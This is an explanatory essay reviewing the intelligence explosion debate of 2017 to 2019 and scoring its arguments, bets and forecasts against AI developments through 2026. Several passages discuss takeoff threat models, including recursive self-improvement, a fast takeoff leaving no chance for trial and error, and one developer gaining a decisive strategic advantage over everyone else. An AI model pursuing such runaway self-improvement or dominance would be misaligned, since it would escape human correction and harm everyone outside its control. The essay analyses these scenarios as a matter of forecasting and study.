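# How the intelligence explosion arguments of 2017 to 2019 have fared

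## The debate of 2017 to 2019

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI itself, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and for decades it was discussed mostly by philosophers, futurists and science fiction writers. Between late 2017 and the end of 2019, AI researchers, economists and a few independent writers made the argument much more specific by setting out the mechanisms that might cause such an acceleration and those that might limit it. No AI system could yet contribute much to building the next one, so they had to reason from analogies, economic models and a few striking results in games.

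### Good's argument and its vocabulary

Good had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument that follows takes up only a few lines, which François Chollet quoted in 2017 at the head of his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. It has two steps:

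1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
2. Those machines could design better ones again, and the repetition would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

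Step 1 follows almost directly from the definition. Step 2 depends on each round of redesign being quick and producing large gains, and Good gave no reason to expect that. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If every later one takes half as long as the one before, ten redesigns fit inside two years. If every later one takes twice as long, because the easy improvements were made first, ten redesigns take 1,023 years. Machines improve machines in both cases, but only the halving case is an explosion. Much of the debate between 2017 and 2019 was about which case AI research would resemble, and why.

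In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. A company that uses one model to develop its successor fits this definition, even if no program rewrites its own code. The older idea was narrower. In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, coined the term "seed AI" for a first system, slightly better than humans at general problem-solving, that would start designing its own improvements. By 2017 he treated recursive self-improvement as only one input into "capability gain", his preferred term for how a cognitive system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation.

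Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from minor to overwhelming influence on the world. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long and how abrupt it is, and "foom" is slang for a very fast one. The blogger Scott Alexander later explained why the difference matters in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). In a slow takeoff, people can see what is coming, test systems that are still weaker than humans, involve governments, and correct mistakes along the way. In a fast one, people get little warning and must have the necessary safety methods ready before the dangerous system exists, with no chance of trial and error on it.

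### AI at the time, and why the argument came back

In October 2017 the London laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that could play only the board game Go. It started with the rules and no records of human games, and learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training it won all hundred games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

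GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was a language model trained to predict the next word in text from millions of web pages. OpenAI at first withheld the full version because it feared misuse. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of passable English before becoming incoherent. It could also translate a little and answer some questions, though it had not been specifically trained to do either. It could not write a working program of any length.

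Some AI research was already automated. Google's AutoML project, from 2017, automatically searched for neural-network designs within a range of options that people had set beforehand. This was only a small part of a researcher's job, so both sides still had to speculate about how automating the rest would go.

Good's idea had been gaining followers for some years before AlphaGo Zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought it to a wide audience. Chollet complained that famous business leaders were ranking the danger above nuclear war and climate change, and that ordinary graduate students in machine learning endorsed the idea. He also cited a 2015 email survey of AI researchers in which 29% of respondents called an intelligence explosion "likely" or "highly likely", and a further 21% considered it a serious possibility. Such views explain why a critic would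 write against the idea, but an opinion survey about an unprecedented event is poor evidence that the event will happen.

### The people and the texts

Several of the positions were already about ten years old. In 2008 Yudkowsky had debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries and no single moment stands out. Yudkowsky, as Alexander retells it, thought AI would go from roughly human-like to vastly superintelligent in between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains. That part of the debate came to look dated as machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading, but the disagreement about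 pace continued.

The economists came to the subject from the study of growth. In the autumn of 2017 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb circulated *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which measured how much research effort was needed to sustain progress in areas such as computer chips and crop yields. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treated AI as the latest stage in more than two centuries of automation. They asked under what conditions AI could produce a "singularity", and suggested that growth may depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

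Chollet, a Google engineer and creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published his essay in November 2017. It has circulated under two titles, one with "impossibility" and the other with "implausibility", and its arguments are closer to a claim of impossibility. He held that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that self-improving systems in the real world run into bottlenecks and advance at a roughly steady pace. In December, MIRI published Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which goes through the essay almost passage by passage. Yudkowsky wanted to show that Chollet's arguments fail on their own terms and expressly did not try to make the whole case for an explosion, so accepting every rebuttal does not give a reader a positive reason to expect one.

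Two attempts to organize the debate appeared within a day of each other in February 2018. AI Impacts, a small research group led by Katja Grace, published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a list of reasons to expect a sudden leap near artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work), with counterarguments to each. The group found none of the reasons convincing but called the question open. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) explained that the group made the list because years of argument had changed few minds and much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. She noted that Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had the same idea at the same time. His essay "Takeoff speeds" became the standard statement of the gradualist view that somewhat weaker AI will have transformed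 the world before the most powerful systems arrive.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) accepted that AI would speed up AI research, perhaps enormously. He expected the improvement to come from a whole industry of specialised tools and services, and saw no need for a single agent working on itself. Hanson (2019) returned to the topic that February in a post called *How lumpy AI services?*, where he compared fears about AI with Marx and Engels's forecast that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry.

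Hanson's "lumpiness" is the degree to which a field advances through a few big improvements rather than many small ones. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, a note on a conversation with him that autumn, recorded another source of disagreement. Hanson thought human-level AI was a century away, perhaps several, while Bergal gave AI researchers' estimate as 50 years. She suspected that much of his disagreement with people worried about AI risk came from this difference. If so, they disagreed partly about when AI would arrive, which is a separate question from how fast things would move once it did.

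### Three questions that often run together

The texts share a vocabulary, but they do not always share a question. At least three are in play.

Good asked whether progress accelerates, that is, whether AI's own contribution to research keeps raising the rate of improvement. Answering this requires a measure of progress over several years and a way to separate AI's contribution from that of extra money, chips and people.

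A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance that puts capability far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts measured the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. In computer chess ratings, for example, the group found a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years. Whether progress jumps depends on what one measures and how one extends the old trend, and the group acknowledged using judgment to extend it.

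One question is how far the leading developer is ahead of the next, and whether that lead could grow until the leader can impose its will on everyone else, which the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage. The overall speed of the field does not settle this, because ten companies can all advance quickly without any of them pulling ahead.

Acceleration, a jump in progress and a long lead for one company can each happen without the others. A feedback loop in which each step comes slightly faster than the last produces acceleration without a jump. AI Impacts made this point about the intelligence explosion itself, but added that a loop that sped up enough, soon enough, would feel much like a jump to the people living through it. A clever new algorithm could deliver a decade's worth of gains at once, after which progress returns to its old pace. Yudkowsky conceded something similar in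 the MIRI reply, observing that Go programs had just improved at an impressive speed without anything he would remotely call a seed AI. A company could also open up a long lead by outspending its rivals for long enough, even in a field that neither accelerates nor jumps.

The confusion is understandable, because the scenario that started the debate contains all three. In his retrospective *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes described a small team with very little computing power building a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, by recursive self-improvement. Progress accelerates so steeply that it looks like a jump, and it happens inside one project while the others make no progress. People who learned about the subject through this scenario could easily take evidence for one part of it as evidence for the whole.

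Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made a similar complaint in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). He separated a "sudden emergence" hypothesis, that AGI will arrive abruptly, from an "explosive aftermath" hypothesis, that progress will accelerate sharply once AGI exists. Writers had often discussed the two together, as though each depended on the other, and he thought sudden emergence was the less likely.

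Sorting the authors by question also changes who disagrees with whom. Christiano, usually cast as Yudkowsky's opponent, agreed that AI which develops better AI leads to runaway growth. He doubted that there would be a sudden jump, since AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. Drexler also expected acceleration, but saw no reason for it to take place inside one system. Among the main essayists, only Chollet rejected the acceleration outright, so he would have had little reason to worry about the other questions.

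The questions are still not fully independent. AI Impacts thought that a decisive advantage for one party arguably requires a large jump, because without one the competitors are never far behind. Grace believed that somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that it was less likely. A very steep acceleration might have the same effect as a jump. If a year's worth of progress takes a week, a rival two weeks behind is behind by two years' worth of progress.

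### AI from 2020 to 2026

The debate took place just before language models became useful, and nearly all the evidence that bears on it came later. These are the main events:

- May 2020: OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as GPT-2. It could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt.
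- November 2020: DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won an international contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, by a wide margin.
- June 2021: GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which used an OpenAI model to complete programmers' code. AI had begun to help write ordinary software, including the software of AI companies.
- Late 2021: Yudkowsky and Christiano resumed the takeoff argument in a long written exchange, now with GPT-3 as a shared example.
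- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought language models to the general public. GPT-4 followed in March 2023.
- September 2024: OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning model" trained to work through a problem at length before answering.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, about four months after the o1 preview.
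- February 2025: Anthropic previewed Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs programs on a developer's computer with limited supervision.
- May 2025: Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses the company's Gemini models to write and test algorithms. One of its results slightly shortened the training of Gemini itself.
- July 2025: Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.
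- November 2025: Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out within a week of each other.
- August 2026: Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research, and reported that people building AI feared a violent acceleration soon.

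## How to score an argument instead of a forecast

A forecast that gives an event a probability and a deadline is simple to score once the deadline has passed. The texts of 2017 to 2019 contain very few such forecasts. Chollet wrote that self-improving systems advance at a roughly steady pace, but he gave no way to measure pace in AI. Drexler described an industry that improves its own tools, but he gave no schedule. The clearest numbers in the debate, Hanson's century or more and the AI researchers' 50 years, concern only when human-level AI will arrive. Christiano came closest to a usable threshold. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year, but nobody can apply that test until economic growth is far faster than it is now.

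Most of the authors offered mechanisms, or accounts of what would make progress speed up or slow down, instead of forecasts. A mechanism can also be wrong. Testing one requires working out what it implies for the years before superintelligence exists and comparing that with what has happened.

### From an argument to an observation

One of Hanson's claims from 2008 allows the whole exercise from start to finish. It concerns Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to give a computer common sense by entering facts about the world by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a long post from 2023 on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes Hanson's case for it. In steps:

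1. The argument: AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little.
2. The mechanism: once people have typed in enough knowledge, a system can ask questions, read, and learn the rest for itself.
3. What this implies before superintelligence: systems that can use Cyc's database should come earlier than systems that can use ordinary writing.
4. The observation: language models such as GPT-3 learned from ordinary writing and had no need of Cyc.

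At step 3, a later reader can easily attribute to an author something the author never said, but Hanson had written out that step himself. In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* by Jotto999 (2022), Zack M. Davis quoted Hanson's expectation that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible "well before" AIs able to use "random human writings". The reverse happened, so the claim failed. This counts only against typing knowledge in by hand. The broader belief behind it, that AI needs a huge stock of human knowledge, is a separate claim with its own evidence.

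Four verdicts are enough to record how such an exercise ends:

- *Borne out*: what the mechanism implied has happened, and people who rejected the mechanism had reason to expect something else.
- *Contradicted*: the circumstances that the claim is about have arisen, and something else happened.
- *Mixed*: the mechanism implied several observable things and only some of them happened, or the answer depends on which of two reasonable measures one picks.
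- *Not yet tested*: the circumstances have not arisen, or both sides would have expected what happened.

Hanson's claim about Cyc is contradicted. The second half of the definition of "borne out" matters because nobody earns credit for predicting what everybody in the debate expected, such as faster computers.

Claims about what follows the full automation of AI research belong under "not yet tested". One example is "once AI does all the work of AI researchers, each generation of AI will arrive faster than the last". This claim applies only after full automation, and in August 2026 Booth still described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research, so neither had done so. A decade of slow or fast progress before that point would not test the claim.

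The author's other successes and failures do not change this. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc but, according to the 2023 post, expected far too little of computing power. We can't tell from either what a company full of automated researchers would achieve. Readers can reasonably trust someone more after a few good calls, but that trust belongs in the odds they give a claim before looking at the evidence on it.

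Partial automation provides some indirect evidence about full automation. AI already does some research tasks, and one can check whether research as a whole has sped up as a result. That tests a related claim, which should be scored separately. The result is evidence about full automation only to the extent that one expects automating the last tasks to have similar effects to automating the first.

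### Putting a number on surprise

A likelihood ratio measures the evidence on a claim more finely than the verdicts do. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a claim's holders would have given the observed outcome a 10% chance and its opponents 60%. The outcome then multiplies the odds on the claim by 10/60, or one sixth. A reader who started at even odds should now hold odds of 6 to 1 against the claim, a probability of about 14%. A reader who started out 90% sure, with odds of 9 to 1 in favour, should now hold odds of 9 to 6, or 60%. The two readers still disagree, although both have responded correctly to the same evidence.

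The holders gave the opposite outcome a 90% chance and the opponents gave it 40%, so it would have multiplied the odds by 2.25 in the claim's favour. The holders stood to lose more than they could gain, as people usually do when they call something very unlikely.

If a claim's condition has not been met, the evidence so far is almost equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Someone who believes full automation would lead to an intelligence explosion and someone who doesn't might each have given a 50% chance to the AI progress of the past few years. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the odds on the claim don't change. In practice the ratio may differ slightly from 1, because early trends are weak evidence about later ones.

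The opponents' 60% is only a stand-in for "the claim is false", and it works badly when the outcome surprises both camps. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had a simpler design and handled a wider range of subjects than even he had argued for against Hanson. A ratio between two such views can heavily favour one of them even if that view is poor.

This debate has produced one real likelihood ratio between major figures. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky each gave a probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano, who wrote up the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put it at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as a flat 16%. A gold would therefore double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, giving him one bit of credit. Four years without a gold would multiply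 the odds by 92/84 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. The gold came in July 2025, and Christiano conceded.

Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was a poor test of extending trends, because automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extend, and of whether progress is gradual in crowded fields, because few people had invested in this one. Even so, he wrote in advance that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. He had also suggested that observers who gave the two men equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought this far too strong, given how little effort either man had put into the question, and proposed something nearer 5%. Christiano moved the suggestion to a footnote and agreed that leaving the weights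 alone would be reasonable.

So even with two explicit probabilities and an undisputed result, people still had to judge what the bet implied about the larger theories. The pair had looked for better bets but found them hard to frame. They could have bet on very fast economic growth before the end of the world, but Christiano saw no way to pay out until right before the end.

### An earlier attempt on the same two debaters

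*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* remains the fullest attempt to score this kind of argument, although it covers an earlier round of the debate. Its author worked from one fixed text of about 700 pages, which contains the blog debate that began in 2008, an in-person debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, and later summaries by both men, up to 2013. Using a single document makes it harder to pick out only the flattering or embarrassing lines, and having two debaters allows each to be judged against the other. The author selected points on which strong evidence had since come in, then applied an informal likelihood ratio, without numbers, by asking whether the following years would have surprised a reader who believed Hanson more than one who believed Yudkowsky.

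The author sorted the results into easy calls and hard ones. Yudkowsky won two of the five easy calls, because Cyc was a dead end and AI looked set to arrive before anyone could run a scanned human brain on a computer. Hanson won the other three, on the importance of computing power, on whether AI systems can share what they have learned, and on whether one project's improvements help the others. The hard calls, on whether AI needs human knowledge and whether simple designs work across many subjects, depended on how one interpreted the two men's claims.

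The author judged Hanson slightly ahead overall, based on a small sample, but acknowledged that other weightings could produce anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

That margin is fragile, partly because the two calls about sharing are nearly the same call, as the author half acknowledged by saying that the second mirrors the first. If they count once, the easy calls are tied at two each, and the result depends on whether computing power matters more than Cyc. The author thought it did, which seems right. The call on brain scanning adds little to Yudkowsky's score. Hanson thought scanned brains were only marginally more likely to come first, so he gave AI nearly an even chance, and even an opponent who was certain of AI could gain a ratio of little more than 2.

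Some readers disagreed with the rulings. One thought that a supposedly easy question, the sharing of learned content, should have been decided in Yudkowsky's favor because companies mostly train each new system from scratch. The same reader thought it reasonable to delay judging most of the questions, since the events that Yudkowsky and Hanson were really arguing about had not happened. Another thought the post was too kind to Hanson, because his admiration for Cyc suggested that he should not have expected deep learning (the training of large neural networks) to work at all.

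The harshest comment was about the whole exercise. The commenter distinguished the forecaster's skill of predicting the future from the astrologer's skill of writing things that people will later take for correct predictions, and suggested that a prediction may have been astrology if people are still arguing about how it came out after its time is up. This is a fair description of the hard calls, but it goes too far for claims like the one about Cyc, where Hanson named two things and said which would come first.

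### Predictions with dates on them

While the essayists were still arguing, the roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite approach and published a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. They covered self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to end in 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviewed the predictions for the eighth time. He has not changed the 2018 wording and has promised a review every January until 2050. He judged that the predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

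Anyone can check such a table without the author's help, which is a large advantage over an essay, but scoring it still takes a surprising amount of judgment. Brooks had to add a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that appear to have happened but are not what their makers promised. His main example is driverless taxis, because people still step in to help the cars. This category works in his favour, but in mid-2026 he made a change that worked against him. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) explains that he now counts taxis with remote human helpers. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large American cities before 2028, and the change makes that prediction easier to refute. In the same table, he predicted that no driverless taxi service would offer free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in any major American city before 2032.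 If taxis with remote helpers count there too, Waymo's existing service probably refutes that prediction.

"No earlier than" is also a forgiving form of prediction. Brooks gave 2032 as the earliest year for people on Mars to use cargo sent ahead of them. He now considers that date wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark the prediction "not wrong" when the year comes. This type of prediction tests whether its author was sceptical enough, but doesn't penalise him for naming a date that turns out to be decades too early.

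His table and the essays have opposite weaknesses. Brooks says he based his dates on his sense of how fast research ideas, hype, deployment and economic change usually move, developed over 42 years in the field. When a date proves correct, readers learn that his sense of these speeds was good, but little about any particular mechanism. The essays describe their mechanisms at length but don't give dates.

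### Where the scoring goes wrong

Hindsight is the most obvious danger, especially for the "who would have been more surprised" test. Davis pointed out in a comment on Jotto999's post that explaining afterwards why your view was not surprised takes little more effort than defending the view in the first place. In April 2022, the forecasts for advanced AI on the website Metaculus had just moved about five years closer, and Yudkowsky wondered in public what they would look like in three more years. A month later they jumped again, and he claimed a successful advance prediction. Eli Tyre replied in the same discussion that if the forecasts had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter said that most Metaculus users would have expected a five-year drop at some point in the next three years. If so, both sides would have expected the movement, and the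 ratio is near 1. The forecast was volatile, standing at 2036 in July 2022, 2043 in September, and later 2038.

The choice of what to score can settle the result before the scoring starts. Brooks recalls that he nearly included a prediction of when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the subject. That was sensible, and it makes his record look better. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dropped a planned section of suggestive extra items because it might look like an attempt to tilt the outcome. For the essays of 2017 to 2019, the safest course is to score every major mechanism, including those that can only be marked "not yet tested".

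Charitable rereading is harder to notice because it feels fair. Yudkowsky later recalled having told Hanson that humans design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", a point that would fit the success of general-purpose language models very well. The 2023 author searched the 700 pages for this point and could not find it. Brooks similarly counts large language models as the big new thing in AI that he predicted would arrive no earlier than 2023, but he wrote "beyond deep learning" in his table, and large language models are deep learning. The remedy is to go back to the original wording and ask what an ordinary reader at the time would have expected from it.

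The result also depends on when one does the scoring. At the end of 2024, three of the four olympiads in the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet had passed without an AI winning gold. An AI had reached silver-medal standard that July, but Christiano had said beforehand that a silver would earn Yudkowsky no credit. Anyone scoring strictly by those terms would have had Christiano slightly ahead. Seven months later he had lost, though neither man's reasoning had changed.

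For this reason, each mechanism from 2017 to 2019 gets two verdicts, one for the end of 2025 and one for December 2026. At the earlier date, coding agents such as Claude Code were less than a year old, and most of the evidence concerned AI as an assistant to human researchers. By the later date, Booth had found the leading companies racing to automate the research itself. A verdict that is the same at both dates does not depend on the latest news. If a verdict changed because of an event in 2026, a reader who doubts that event's importance can use the earlier one. The later verdicts will also become outdated, and those marked "not yet tested" could change quickly if one of the companies succeeds in automating research.

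## Is there a general intelligence to improve?

In Good's argument, intelligence is a quantity that a machine can have more of and can use to build a successor with even more. Chollet's first objection was that no such general quantity exists. If he was right, the speed of successive redesigns hardly matters, because improving a machine's brain alone would achieve very little.

### Intelligence as a fit to a situation

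In the passages that MIRI quoted, Chollet's argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence fits a particular situation. An octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being a human, and each AI system of 2017 could do one narrow thing, such as play Go or sort images into known categories.
2. Nothing can be intelligent in general. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no method of solving problems beats random chance across all possible problems.
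3. Most human ability sits in civilisation, meaning language, books, tools and other people, and comparatively little of it in the individual brain.
4. Improving the brain alone therefore achieves little, much as speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise the output of a factory.

To support the claim about situations, Chollet imagined putting a newborn human brain into an octopus at the bottom of the sea. Human brains come with built-in expectations of hands, a mouth and moving eyes, so he doubted such a brain would survive more than a few days. For the claim about civilisation, he pointed out that feral children never acquire language and that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world.

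He drew two conclusions about AI. The first is that a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve about as much today as a smart person does. The second is that, since building human-level AI takes a whole civilisation, a single AI could not build an AI greater than itself, "no more than any of us can". His arguments from bottlenecks and from the steady pace of science are separate from this one.

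### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the "no free lunch" theorem in 1997. It applies to methods that search for the best solution to a problem by trying one candidate after another. Averaged over every possible problem, all such methods perform only as well as picking new candidates at random. A method that beats chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others.

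The same is true of predicting coin flips. If all eight possible sequences of three flips are equally likely and the first two flips are heads, the third is still as likely to be tails as heads, so no rule can predict it more than half the time. This remains true after a thousand heads in a row if every sequence of 1,001 flips was equally likely to begin with.

In practice, anyone who saw a thousand heads in a row would conclude that the coin had two heads. Sequences with simple causes turn up far more often in the real world than they would if every sequence were equally likely. Yudkowsky's reply depends on this difference. His example was Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to learn how biased a coin is. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads on the next flip a probability of

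(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

The rule puts the probability of heads at 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. It contains no information about any particular coin, but it adapts to whatever bias the coin has.

When the coin is fair, this adaptability makes Laplace's rule predict slightly worse than constant 50–50 guessing, because the rule reacts to meaningless runs. Yudkowsky conceded that the lunch isn't free, but "it's not all that expensive". In a thousand flips of a fair coin, the rule typically gives the actual sequence about a sixteenth of the probability that 50–50 guessing would. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule typically gives the sequence a probability about 2<sup>150</sup> times higher than 50–50 guessing would.

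He then put several predictors in order of generality. A rule that always gives 73% works for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule works for any fixed bias but misses patterns such as heads, tails, tails, repeated. A person can also notice those patterns. Solomonoff induction ranks above the person. It is an ideal method that covers every pattern a computer could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, though no real computer can run it. Each method works in more kinds of world than the one before, and that is enough to make it more general.

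The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies* (2017), more bluntly called the theorem trivial and thought that citing it to show anything useful about AI's limits was "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, and he thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side.

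Yudkowsky and Aaronson are right about the theorem. It rules out a method that beats chance in every conceivable world, and nobody in the debate had proposed one. Self-improvement doesn't even require human breadth, since a machine that was superb at AI research but poor at other tasks would be enough. But the coin example doesn't show how much room there is above the human level, because the only predictor that Yudkowsky placed above people is one that nobody can build.

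### Clever individuals and large populations

Without the theorem, Chollet's argument depends mainly on his claim about civilisation. Yudkowsky thought that the modest achievements of very clever people proved little, because people are all so alike. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the normal size, and he could not have inherited complicated mental machinery that other people lack. If an adaptation needs ten genetic parts and half the population carries each one, all ten come together in only about one person in a thousand, too rarely for evolution to favour them. Yudkowsky also noted that the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would have been a poor reason to expect humans never to reach the Moon.

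He answered the point about feral children in a similar way. Human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution could let their development depend on company, just as the visual cortex needs visual input to develop properly. This dependence does not show how much information other people supply, or how long a machine would take to absorb it. An AI in an octopus body might need some practice, but three days could be enough.

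His answer to the claim that only a civilisation can build AI was weaker. He cited a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under four masters. A crowd evidently doesn't think thousands of times better than one person. But the crowd had to agree on one move at a time, whereas researchers can split a field into separate problems and work on them all at once.

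Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, found Chollet's essay through Aaronson's post and was surprised to agree with parts of it. He accepted that intelligence alone has rarely given anyone great influence, citing the sad life of the child prodigy William James Sidis. He expected some algorithm to reach an IQ of 300 soon but did not think the number would mean much. He disagreed with Chollet about the pace of science, which he thought was accelerating because people use each advance to make the next. For example, physicists run computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. He thought a simulated population of average humans would also speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

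Barak's response is the most useful of the three because he accepts Chollet's premise about civilisation and still predicts acceleration. If ability belongs to populations with good tools, a company could get it by running a large population of AI researchers and giving them good tools. Chollet's argument works best against an intelligence explosion driven by one machine thinking in isolation. That was a common picture in 2017, but an explosion could happen in other ways.

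### AlphaGo Zero and the value of human knowledge

Hanson had defended a similar view of civilisation in his debate with Yudkowsky. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* records, he imagined giving some people improved mental architecture and isolating them in a forest. He expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them, because it would keep everything people had accumulated since they first had language. Yudkowsky argued that the architecture of the human mind had let people outcompete animals with a head start of millions of years.

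When AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017, Yudkowsky thought it settled much of this. Go players had centuries of recorded games, standard opening sequences, and experts who taught children from an early age. DeepMind's program used none of it and played better as a result. Yudkowsky read Hanson as implying that such accumulated knowledge should have been a "bulwark against rapid gains in AI capability". In the MIRI reply, he asked why a future "AGI Zero" could not overtake human science in the same way.

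Hanson answered that this was a very small piece of evidence. His view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without human knowledge, and a Go program is a narrow tool. If so, both men would have expected something like AlphaGo Zero sooner or later, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The nature of Go supports Hanson. The rules are a complete simulator of the game, so a program can easily play millions of games and always find out who won. There is no comparable simulator for medicine or running a company. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection and pointed out that humans needed centuries to develop their knowledge of Go even though they had the same rules. That is good evidence that people learn slowly from a given amount of experience, but it does not show that experience is as easy to get in other fields.

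DeepMind's later system for the video game StarCraft II started from records of human play. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* wrongly adds OpenAI's Dota 2 system as a second example. That system learned by playing against itself, although its engineers designed intermediate rewards and scripted some decisions by hand.

Language models are much stronger evidence. Developers train them on a large share of everything people have written, and this training made them both fluent and broad. Choosing the text became a specialty of its own. Google's 2023 paper on its PaLM 2 model credits 18 authors for the data section, more than for the architecture. The view that broad AI would need a vast stock of human knowledge is *borne out* at the end of 2025 and in December 2026, and Hanson and Chollet both deserve credit for it.

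But Chollet drew the wrong conclusion from this. If human ability is largely in books, papers and computer code, a machine can read them. Yudkowsky asked in 2017, "It can't eat the Internet?", and within three years GPT-3 had learned from a large part of it. Broad AI turned out to need human knowledge, but it could absorb that knowledge quickly. A person spends two decades learning a small fraction of what humans know, while a developer can train a model on far more within months.

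### Beyond human examples

A model trained only to predict text learns mostly to write what people would write. Developers overcome this limit with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, which doesn't require anyone to demonstrate a solution. The model attempts a mathematical problem or a program many times. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs each program against tests, and training then makes the successful approaches more likely.

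In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). No one had found this result before, so the model could not have copied it from human work. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it credited to advances in text-based pretraining and reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

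The same model also wrote software for situations that were new to it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a maze game with guards, in which the model had to discover the rules. In a setup that let it run code, Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and finally one that compared its predictions with what happened.

These systems resemble the original AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games and then let it improve by playing against itself. Today's leading models also start with human text and then improve by trial and error, and their developers have not found a way to train them without the text. The verdict on Yudkowsky's claim that accumulated knowledge is a weak barrier is therefore *mixed* at both dates. The claim looks considerably better supported in December 2026 than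 it did a year earlier, when AI had matched the best students at the mathematical olympiad but had overturned few beliefs held by professional mathematicians. The strongest evidence still comes from fields where someone can check an answer reliably.

Outside those fields the models are less impressive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its overall index of AI capabilities.

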